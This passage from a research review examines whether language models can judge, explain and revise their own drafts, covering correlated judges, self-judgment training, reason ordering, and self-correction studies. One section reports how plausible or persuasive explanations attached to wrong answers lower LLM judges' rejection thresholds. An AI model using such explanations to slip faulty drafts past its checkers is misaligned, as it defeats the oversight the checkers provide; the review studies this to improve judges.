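effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 here, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges would bring the total above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 votes, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. Watts and Sokol's checkers were repeated calls to a single model with a single prompt, which probably overlap even more.

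A judge can also rank drafts instead of passing or failing them. When Ye and Ng used one of their judges to pick the best of 32 answers from WizardLM-13B, a small open model, the model's win rate against GPT-4-turbo rose from 12.0% to 15.9%, a modest gain for generating 32 times as many answers.

### Verdicts as training labels

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, used verdicts to train the model that gave them. Their method is called SELF-JUDGE (it has no connection with Ye and Ng's paper of the same name), and it works as follows:

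1. A Llama-2-7B model learns from a set of answer pairs in which someone has marked the better one. It learns to write answers like the better ones, and also to name the better answer of a pair with a single token, A or B.
2. The model writes two new answers to a prompt.
3. A frozen copy of the model picks the better one. It sees the pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first.
4. Training shifts the model towards the chosen answer and away from the other, and the process repeats with new prompts.

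SELF-JUDGE doesn't need the separate reward model that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback uses to score answers. After training on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the SELF-JUDGE model won 44.9% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model. The standard method won 33.5%, and direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, won 35.1%. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, SELF-JUDGE led direct preference optimisation by only half a percentage point (80.8% against 80.3%).

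The judge agreed with human preferences on only about 68% of held-out pairs from the helpfulness data, where guessing would get 50%. That error rate would be hard to accept in a system that withholds answers. The errors matter less in training, which uses thousands of pairs, because random mistakes partly cancel out. However, the model will learn any consistent bias in the judgments.

Lee and colleagues raised the judge's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 80.5% to 81.6% by training it to judge by named principles, and to 84.0% by adding written reasons to the training data. The model gives its verdict before its reasons, so the improvement came from training on the reasons rather than from writing them out before judging.

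SELF-JUDGE needs labelled pairs from people or a stronger model before it can start. Lee and colleagues also did no safety testing, so their results concern helpfulness and general quality more than how well a model follows a constitution.

### Whether models can choose among their own answers

The main objection is that a model may be no better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this. They had a model write four answers to each question, then scored one picked at random to measure how well the model answers. Next, they showed the model all four, asked it to choose the best, and scored its choice. If models judge better than they write, the answers they choose should score higher than the random ones.

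Models mostly did not improve their results by choosing among their own answers. The tests covered school mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, and by the paper's count 54 of 56 comparisons showed no statistically significant gain, though the results table lists 55. Some models did worse by choosing. Llama-2-70B-Chat fell from 42.5% to 36.6% in mathematics, while GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model in the study, rose from 93.6% to 94.3%. Including more worked examples or written reasoning in the prompt made little difference to the Llama-2 chat models.

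However, the test measures how much a model gains by choosing, not how well it detects faults. Choosing cannot help when all four answers are right or all four are wrong, and a model that gets 93.6% of questions right will often produce four right answers. The lack of a significant gain is also weak evidence that there was none. The four strongest models did slightly better by choosing on nearly every task, and within each group of models the gain tended to grow with capability. These models are now two or more generations old, so the study's main result is of historical interest, though the gain may have kept growing with capability.

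The objection also counts against revision, since a model that can't spot a bad answer has little basis for fixing it. Jiang and colleagues repeated parts of the Self-Refine experiments and asked the models to compare their rewrites with the earlier versions. The models preferred the rewrite between 46.5% and 58.7% of the time, depending on the task. Some rewrites scored better simply because they were longer.

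Jiang and colleagues accept that a model can label training pairs usefully even if it cannot identify its single best answer, because telling a very good answer from a very bad one is easier. When they replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, which were easy to rule out, models were much better at choosing the right answer than at answering the question themselves.

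*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that recent models are still weak at verifying their own answers. It finds that training them to solve problems better doesn't make them better at verifying, but training them to verify improves both skills.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and their ability to recognise it held up better than their ability to produce it when they were later trained on other material. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

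The wrong answers in that study came from the experimenters, which probably explains much of the difference. A model's own wrong answers should be harder for it to reject, because it has already treated them as plausible. Davidson and colleagues also found that a model trained on a new answer to an old question began to give the new answer but continued to accept the old one as correct, so as a judge it would pass an out-of-date draft.

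### Whether rules are easier to check

Supporters of judging can reply that Jiang and colleagues mostly tested whether answers were correct, while a judge applying a constitution checks whether an answer breaks a rule. A judge may have to solve a math problem again to check the answer, but it can tell whether a reply gives away a password just by reading it.

Watts and Sokol's two tests fit this reply. Their checkers caught similar shares of the faults in both (79% in mathematics and 82% in the password test), but they wrongly rejected 27% of the correct mathematical answers and only 5% of the safe replies. The password checkers had the lower false-rejection rate even though they used an older model. Still, each test used a single prompt, and the password rule was very clear, whereas a principle such as "be balanced" leaves much more to the judge's interpretation.

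*SDGO* (2025) reports a much larger gap. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, identified 100% of the harmful requests in a test but defended against only 21% of them when answering. The model evidently failed to use its ability to detect harm when it answered, and SDGO trains models to use that ability by making their own verdicts the training signal. But the model judged requests, not drafts, and a draft can be harmless even when the request is harmful. A detection rate of 100% also means little without a false-alarm rate.

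None of these experiments compared how well the same model checked its own drafts for correctness and for compliance with a rule. The reply is plausible, particularly for narrow rules, but the evidence for it is indirect.

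## The case for asking the judge to explain

A one-letter verdict takes little compute to produce, but it doesn't show whether the judge misread the draft. Asking for reasons may reveal a misreading, and it may also improve the verdict. People use "explanation" for three different texts, and the effect depends on who writes the reasons and when.

The judge can write its reasons before or after its verdict. The model that wrote the draft can also attach its own justification, which in the shopkeeper's case might be that owners need the list of shoplifting methods to protect their stock. The judge then reads an argument for passing the draft but explains nothing itself.

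### Why order matters

Because a language model writes from left to right, reasons that come first are part of the input from which it computes its verdict:

P(verdict) = the sum, over all the reasons the model might write, of P(reasons) × P(verdict given those reasons).

A pass may be nearly certain if the judge's reasons mention who owns the shop, but unlikely if they focus on swapped price tags. Writing the reasons first can therefore hurt as well as help, because a misreading in the reasons can carry over into the verdict. Reflect puts its critique before the rewrite so that the critique can influence the rewrite in the same way.

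A model that gives its verdict first will probably write reasons to justify that verdict. However, many current models write hidden reasoning before their visible reply, so a verdict at the start of the reply may still be based on reasoning. Reasons written after a verdict can also improve future verdicts through training, as they did for Lee and colleagues' judge.

### Reasoned labels in Constitutional AI

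In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested whether reasoning first made a model better at choosing between two answers. They used 438 pairs of answers and had already judged which answer in each pair was more helpful, honest and harmless. Models scored well over 90% on the 221 older pairs, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Some paired an evasive answer with one that was harmless and helpful.

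Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy significantly in the larger models, and averaging the probabilities from five chains of reasoning improved it slightly further. Bai and colleagues expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Reasoning also made the judge overconfident. The training procedure used the probability of each letter as a label, so a pair might be labeled 70% A and 30% B. Without written reasoning, these probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that the judge was right about 70% of the time when it gave 70%. But a chain of reasoning usually ends by naming the better answer, so the letter that follows is already determined. The probabilities were therefore close to 0 or 1, even for pairs on which a second chain might have reached the opposite answer.

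Bai and colleagues responded by limiting the probabilities. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range. Without a limit, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

Under the usual formula for preference models, a label of p for the better answer corresponds to a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)) between the two answers' scores. Limiting a 99% label to 60% therefore reduces the gap from 4.6 to 0.41, less than a tenth as much. But the limit also turns nearly every reasoned label into exactly 40% or 60%, so the label still records which answer won but no longer how clear the win was. Sampling several chains for each pair would recover that information, but would take several times the computation.

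Crowdworkers judged the model trained on reasoned labels slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on direct labels. This difference is hard to attribute to reasoning because the judges also differed. A model already trained to be helpful gave the reasoned labels, while a model that had only been pretrained gave the direct ones.

### Removing the explanation from the prompt

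In the more recent *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured whether judges contradict themselves. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and showed the judge all 15 pairs of answers to each question, in both orders. At the easy level, the answers come from six models of very different ability. At the hard level, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality.

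The first measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict fails to reverse when the answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, so it also detects circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Every contradictory pair needs at least one change, so the second measure can't be lower than 15 times the first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro at the easy level, that minimum was 1.08 and the measured value was 1.09, so nearly all of its incoherence came from the order of the answers.

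In the main runs, judges explained themselves before giving a verdict. In a follow-up, Feng and colleagues told the same 13 judges to give only the verdict. The table shows the share of contradictory pairs.

| Judge | Easy, with reasons | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with reasons | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 9.5% | 26.9% | 26.6% |
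| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 10.6% | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 14.2% | 39.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 14.1% | 46.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
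| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 29.6% | 46.4% | 55.9% |

At the easy level, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without reasons. The average inconsistency rate rose from 14.7% to 16.6%, though Llama-3.1-8B accounts for more than half of that rise. At the hard level, seven judges became less consistent and six became more consistent. The average inconsistency rate rose from 41.3% to 43.6%, but without Qwen3-30B it would have risen by 0.6 points. For comparison, when different people judged the two orders of a pair, they contradicted each other on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones.

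Feng and colleagues describe the degradation as widespread at both levels and suggest that at the hard level weaker models need to give reasons while top models don't. The results at the hard level don't fit that pattern well. Qwen3-4B barely changed, the larger Qwen3-30B became 57% less consistent, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model, improved. The prompt may also have removed less reasoning than it appears to, because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason in hidden text before they answer, and an instruction about the visible reply may not have stopped that.

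A consistent judge can still be wrong, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself. Feng and colleagues find that judges with more contradictions also make more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on questions with known labels. But this correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that a given model makes fewer errors when it explains itself. Their test of the two prompts measured only consistency.

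More written argument doesn't guarantee better judgment either. Feng and colleagues had copies of Qwen3-4B debate each pair in different roles before deciding. Contradictions rose from 12.9% to 33.4% at the easy level and from 38.6% to 65.1% at the hard level. Qwen3-30B contradicted itself on 64.9% of hard pairs when it judged without giving reasons and on 51.8% when it used debate, but a single Qwen3-30B judge that explained itself first did so on only 41.3%.

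### When the reasons come with the answer

The author's reasons have a different effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. The researchers then repeated the test with the same answers, adding a supporting explanation of 80 to 100 words to each. GPT-5.4 mini wrote both the answers and the explanations.

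| Explanation attached | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

These columns show the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Detection fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points, and false alarms fell by nearly as much. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change.

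Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, describes it better. Suppose the judge senses how wrong each answer looks and rejects those above a threshold. *Discriminability* is how far apart the right and wrong answers lie on that scale, and the *criterion* describes where the threshold sits:

discriminability = z(d) − z(f)

criterion = ½[z(d) + z(f)]

The function z(p) converts a share p into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A lower criterion means that the judge accepts more readily. Based on the averages in the table, a plain justification lowers the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84, while discriminability goes from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and found a clear average shift of −0.39 in the criterion. The average change in discriminability, +0.04, was indistinguishable from zero. On average, the judges separated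 right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but they accepted more of both.

If 80% of drafts were good and the system withheld the rejected ones, those rates would raise the faulty answers delivered from 11.5% to 14.1% of all drafts. They would also cut the share of good drafts withheld from 18.6% to 10.1%. That tradeoff is bad for medical scans, though it might suit the shopkeeper.

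The judges responded to the content of the explanations. Generic filler with no detail about the question made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, and reasoning borrowed from another question made them much more likely to do so. Persuasive arguments, which used 41 techniques including threats and flattery, worked no better than plain ones. The effect varied by model, with detection falling by about 20 points in the open models but rising in two of the six proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

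Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from being misled by persuasive explanations. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of planted wrong answers they detected from 84% to about 77%.

These results don't show that a judge's own reasons mislead it. In the main test, the judges could reply only with a letter, and Cai and colleagues set hidden reasoning to the lowest level each proprietary model's interface allowed. They also tried several other formats, including one in which the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. In these formats, adding explanations to wrong answers raised their average rating by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test. The judge's own reasoning may reduce the effect but evidently doesn't remove it. When the answer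 and its explanation formed one continuous text, as they do in most real drafts, the rise was 0.20 to 0.23.

The main problem is a shifted threshold, so a developer can try to shift it back. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers increased rejections of wrong answers by 25% relative to the rate with explanations. The effect varied widely between judges, from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of one point for InternVL3.5-8B. Telling the judge to work out its own answer first produced a smaller relative gain of 13%. This was a weak test, because the prompt still required a single-letter response, which left the judge no room to write out its own answer.

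### Whether a reason tells people what to change

Reasons given after a verdict may help the person who receives it, though they can't improve the verdict itself. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tests whether they help, using 141,750 explanations from 20 models. Rule-based software made the decisions, and the models only explained them. The rules covered access to computer systems and eligibility for American food assistance, public housing and student aid.

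In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to bar them. Gemma-4-12B's explanation correctly gives assets over $100,000 as a reason and cites the right regulation, but it omits the home. If they bring their assets under the limit and reapply, the agency will still refuse them because of the home.

Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. When several sets of facts are each enough for a denial, a recourse-valid explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every set. In six of the seven rule systems, 95% to 100% of the denials with two or more correct reasons had no single reason that was recourse-valid on its own. These percentages were calculated as if every combination of facts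 were equally common, so they don't estimate how often real applicants would have this problem.

Checking whether the stated reason is true doesn't catch explanations that leave the person denied even after they act on them. Arunkumar V measured how well this check separated recourse-valid explanations from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 for the smaller open models on denials with one reason and 0.49 on denials with several. Across all 20 models, 37% of the explanations that fully stated one true reason still left the person denied. Model judges asked whether the reasons were correct also passed nearly every explanation. When a strong judge was asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, its verdicts closely matched the exact calculation.

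On denials with several reasons, 92% to 99% of the strongest models' explanations were recourse-valid. Turning on hidden reasoning raised the rate for four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. But when a denial had four or more independent reasons, six of the nine reasoning models fell below 80%. Asking for every rule that caused the denial helped every open model that had room to improve.

Even a recourse-valid explanation may not be good advice, because it can cite the right facts without saying how to change them. Sometimes no advice would be useful. In 86% of the public housing denials with several reasons, facts the applicant can't reasonably change were enough to bar the applicant.

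The same logic should apply to a judge that uses a constitution. If a draft breaks three principles and the judge names only one, the reviser may fix that one and submit a draft that fails again. But principles are vaguer than eligibility rules, so nobody can calculate exactly which changes would reverse the verdict.

### Which reasons to ask for

The evidence supports having the judge write its reasons before its verdict, most clearly for small models comparing answers of plainly different quality. For strong models and close comparisons, the benefit is small or uncertain, and a developer should test the model with and without the request for reasons. Writing the reasons takes time and computation, and in Watts and Sokol's password test each check took more computation than the reply. Reasoning first also spoils the probabilities behind the verdict, which matters if a developer wants to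 use them as training labels or set a threshold on them.

Part of the benefit of explanations may be available with less computation. Feng and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair of answers. This reduced contradictions by 16.1%, apparently because judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. A written principle may already provide some of this consistency if it is specific enough.

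The judge should see the draft author's reasons only when it has to check them, as in a mathematical proof. For a factual answer, the developer can remove them and give the judge only the answer. The judge can write an explanation meant for the user after the verdict, but the prompt should ask for every rule the draft broke, not just the first one the judge finds.

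## Whether models fail at finding errors or at fixing them

When a revised answer is still wrong, either the judge missed the fault or the reviser failed to remove it. If a model can find its errors but can't fix them, the developer should use its verdicts to withhold flagged answers instead of revising them. If the model can't find its errors, neither withholding nor revising only the flagged answers works, because both depend on the verdict. Asking for an explanation doesn't help much either, since the judge can only explain faults it has flagged.

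In the accounting formula, revision corrects a share dr of faulty drafts, where d is the detection rate and r is the repair rate. This share can be low because either rate is low.

### One comparison of all three designs

No study seems to have run all three designs on a model's own drafts under the same written principle. The closest is by Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, where the drafts are short computer programs and the principle is a plain-English requirement. Jin and Chen took over 700 programming tasks from three public test sets and paired each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models) judged each program without running it, under three prompts:

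- The first prompt asks whether the code meets the requirement and allows only yes or no.
- The second asks for yes or no and then a short explanation.
- The third asks for yes or no and, if the answer is no, an explanation that points to specific lines, followed by corrected code.

The models often rejected correct programs, and they misjudged programs more often when the prompt also asked for explanations and fixes. Although every prompt asks for the verdict first, the model reads the whole prompt before giving it, and a request for a fix suggests that something is broken. Jin and Chen think the longer prompts lead models to find fault too often.

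The study mainly measures whether each design's verdict was right, so it doesn't establish which design leaves the user with the best program. The models judged code from the test sets rather than code they had written, and most of those models are now old. Jin and Chen propose using the model's fix to check its verdict. Their filter runs the original program and the corrected version on the same tests, which can show that the original needed no correction.

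Jin and Chen's finding shouldn't count against explanations in general, because their longer prompts asked for the verdict before the reasons, and the order matters. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review code that describes computer chips, using 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules. On three models, Mahmud tested separately the effects of putting the reasons first and of telling the model to trace the logic step by step. Putting the reasons before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. When the verdict still came first, the tracing instruction tripled the length of the output but lowered accuracy by a point. With both changes, the three models gained 11 to 16 points.

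False alarms were a bigger problem than missed bugs in Mahmud's tests. In total, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 59%.

A model can correctly reject buggy code but misidentify the defect, which can lead a reviser to try to fix the wrong fault. Mahmud checked the reasons given for every correct rejection, using two model judges, a third to settle disagreements and a human check of the reasons labelled false. Across all the models, 94% of the reasons matched the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules and identified the actual defect in only 41%.

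### Whether models can judge their own reasoning

Much of the debate goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the source of the GPT-4 results that Reitich later reworked. In these tests, a model answered a question, gave feedback on its answer and then answered again with that feedback in view, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the researchers used an answer key to stop the process once the answer was right. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores.

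| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no help | With answer key | Errors corrected with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step trivia | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% | 4% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% | 44% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% | 19% |
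| GPT-4, multi-step trivia | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% | 20% |

Accuracy fell in every test without the answer key and rose in every test with it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the fundamental problem is detecting errors, because the models can't properly judge whether their reasoning is correct.

The last column makes that conclusion less secure. The answer key identified every error for the models, yet they left most of their errors uncorrected in five of the six rows. The exception is GPT-3.5, which corrected 57% of its errors on common-sense questions. That is barely better than guessing, because these questions have five options, and a model that guessed at random without repeating a rejected answer would correct half its errors in two rounds. GPT-4 corrected only 19%, though this is a small sample (seven of 36 errors), and some of those questions may have had more than one defensible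 answer. These old models seem to have been poor at both finding and fixing errors.

Part of the drop in accuracy without the answer key came from the wording of the review prompt. Llama-2-70B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify its answer and explain. Telling a model to revise without giving a reason can be just as harmful. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), this instruction turned 69 of 265 correct solutions to school mathematics problems into incorrect ones.

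Apparent repairs can also come from better instructions. Self-Refine reported large gains on a task where the model had to write a text that included a given set of words. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt described this requirement more fully than the first prompt did. When they moved the fuller description into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

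By 2025, researchers were separately measuring a model's ability to keep right answers and its ability to correct wrong ones. Yang and colleagues call the first *confidence* and the second *critique*. Some models were strong in confidence and others in critique, and using prompts or worked examples to improve one could make the other worse. This resembles the shifted threshold in Cai and colleagues' judges, since a model that becomes more willing to change its answers will change right ones as well as wrong ones. Yang and colleagues improved both abilities at once, but only by changing the format of the training data.

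### Wrong answers revised more often, with no gain

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* gives the clearest case of models finding errors without usefully fixing them. In its main reasoning test, five models received 709 mathematics questions, each with a chosen answer and four possible rationales, and picked the rationale that best matched the answer. They were then shown their first choice and could keep or change it.

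The models changed wrong choices between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect their errors to some extent. But their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o fell from 80.1% to 78.7%, and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five, rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. Human annotators on the same task improved from 83% to 88% on average.

The accounting formula reconciles these seemingly contradictory results. With four options, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, so the breakage rate is 1. Suppose that 80% of first answers are right and that a changed wrong answer becomes right a third of the time, as it would by guessing. Right answers then outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the model has to change wrong answers at 12 times the rate it changes right ones (4 × 3) to break even. A ratio of 3 lowers accuracy, and even a ratio of 21 raises it only slightly if the model rarely changes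 its answers.

When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected about 17% of them, GPT-4o 33%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. Mistral Large and Llama did much worse than the one in three expected from guessing, probably because they kept their answer or switched to another tempting wrong one. The models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right, which accounted for much of the weaker models' improvement over unaided review.

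On this task, a changed answer is a useful warning that the first one may be wrong, but a poor replacement for it. A developer would do better to respond by withholding the answer or sending it to a stronger model.

The models were much worse at detecting errors when they predicted the star ratings of film reviews. They changed wrong ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones, and every model's error grew after revision. The prompt was partly responsible, because it presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree, which invites changes. A neutral prompt, which asked for a revision only if the model found a specific error, led to far fewer changes and a smaller increase in error.

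The published version tested five models that are now at least a generation old, though it reports the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

### A reviewer from another model family

If a model is bad at reviewing its own work, a different model might do better. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once and got 52 right. Gemini itself, OpenAI's mid-sized open model gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B then each reviewed these solutions. When a reviewer rejected a solution, it wrote a critique, and Gemini revised the solution once.

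Tanveer reports that self-review repaired 15% of the solutions it rejected, compared with 43% for gpt-oss-20b. Both figures are lower than r in the table because they include rejected solutions that were already correct and so couldn't be repaired. The last row is a calculation of what would have happened if the system had withheld the rejected solutions instead of revising them.

| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
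|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (d) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |
| Repair rate (r) | 9 of 41 (22%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 0 of 2 |
| Breakage rate (b) | 3 of 18 (17%) | 0 of 1 | none flagged |
| **Accuracy after revision** | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| **Good among delivered under withholding** | 34 of 41 (83%) | 51 of 72 (71%) | 52 of 98 (53%) |

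For self-review, the formula gives 0.52 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.17) + 0.48 × 0.85 × 0.22, or 0.58. For gpt-oss-20b, the breakage term is zero and the result is 0.64. Both match the observed scores. Self-review led to revisions that repaired nine answers and spoiled three correct ones, while review by gpt-oss-20b led to 12 repairs and spoiled none. The three extra repairs and the three answers not spoiled each account for half of the six-point difference.

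Self-review had the highest detection rate, but it was worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones because it also flagged a third of the correct solutions. In one geometry problem, the solver had correctly counted 17 circles. The reviewer objected that some of the circles must coincide, and the solver changed its answer to 7.

Self-review rejected 18 correct solutions. The solver changed three of them, all for the worse, and returned the same answer for the other 15. Tanveer calls this *revision inertia* and warns that it makes a bad reviewer look safe. If the solver had changed all 18, accuracy would have dropped below the original 52%. But the solver kept its answer much more often when the critique was wrong (83% of cases) than when the answer really was faulty (22%). Reworking a problem probably leads back to a correct answer more reliably than to an incorrect one, which gives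 revision some protection against false alarms.

The best reviewer depends on whether the system revises or withholds rejected answers. Revision worked better with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer. With withholding, self-review would have produced a more reliable set of answers, but for only 41 of the 100 problems. A developer who wanted answers to most of the problems would still choose gpt-oss-20b.

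All of these rates come from small counts. The 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the six-point gain from self-review is not (p = 0.146), nor is the difference between the two (p = 0.238). Because the experiment used only one model in each role, it also can't show whether gpt-oss-20b's gain came from using a different model family or a model that is better at math. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have caused some false alarms. A usage limit also cut short 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which were counted as acceptances, so its true detection rate may be higher than 56%.

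Tanveer cites two earlier studies that point to different weaknesses. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that after a model flagged an error, its revision was still wrong 53% to 94% of the time. Tyen and colleagues found that models struggled to find reasoning errors but could reliably correct them when shown where they were. The two results are compatible if a model can often detect that an answer is wrong but can't identify which step is wrong. In that case, a verdict alone is enough to decide whether to withhold an answer but gives little help in revising it.

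### Whether a model treats its own text differently

One explanation for poor self-review is that a model overlooks errors because it made them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in two places. The model corrects a user who states that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the experimenter plants that statement in the model's own unfinished reply, the model often continues or stops without correcting it.

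Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message).

A value of 0 means the model corrects errors equally well in its own reply and in a user's message, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average was 0.645 across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The tests ranged from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions. Since the models could correct the same errors in a user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

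The blind spot seems to come mostly from training. Ordinary training examples rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while examples written by reasoning models often do. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. However, every item in these tests contains an error, so the figures don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct statement.

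The 64.5% figure doesn't apply directly to the three designs because their judge normally receives the draft in a new message. That is closer to Tsui's user condition, where models did well. The experiment is better evidence that a separate judging call can help than that self-review must fail. Tsui also couldn't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appeared, because errors in the model's reply were always in the middle of a turn and errors from the user always came before a new turn.

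The results on natural errors are less encouraging. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Planted errors are probably easier to reject, as they seemed to be in Davidson and colleagues' study, and attributing a mistake to the user can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Mahmud found a similar but smaller difference in chip code, where reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only nine of 504 planted ones on the same designs.

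A model might also recognize a good correction but reject it because it prefers its own text. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. For each of 85 drafts that broke an instruction, they found one small edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the original conversation, while a model from another family made the same decision without seeing that conversation.

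The models that wrote the originals rejected 15.3% of these good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there was no detectable resistance to edits of a model's own work. In 38 of their 39 rejections, the models that wrote the originals cited a supposed flaw in the edit, and in the other they expressed a preference for the original.

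The comparison is inexact because rejection rates varied far more among the outside judges than among the authors. The outside judges' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, while those of the author families ranged from 13.7% to 17.5%. Whether a family rejected more or fewer edits than its comparison model therefore depends heavily on how strict that model was. All the edits were also good, so a model that accepted everything would have scored perfectly. Guey and Bougault tested only mid-range models and simple instructions, and say that self-preference could still appear in judgments of style or argument.

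Their result is more consistent with Tanveer's experiment than it first appears. A model can easily accept a finished edit that satisfies a simple instruction, whereas a critique of an olympiad solution may be wrong, and even a correct one leaves the solver to work out the fix. If models accept concrete fixes but fail to act well on criticism, their main difficulty is producing the fix.

### Correcting a bias without diagnosing it

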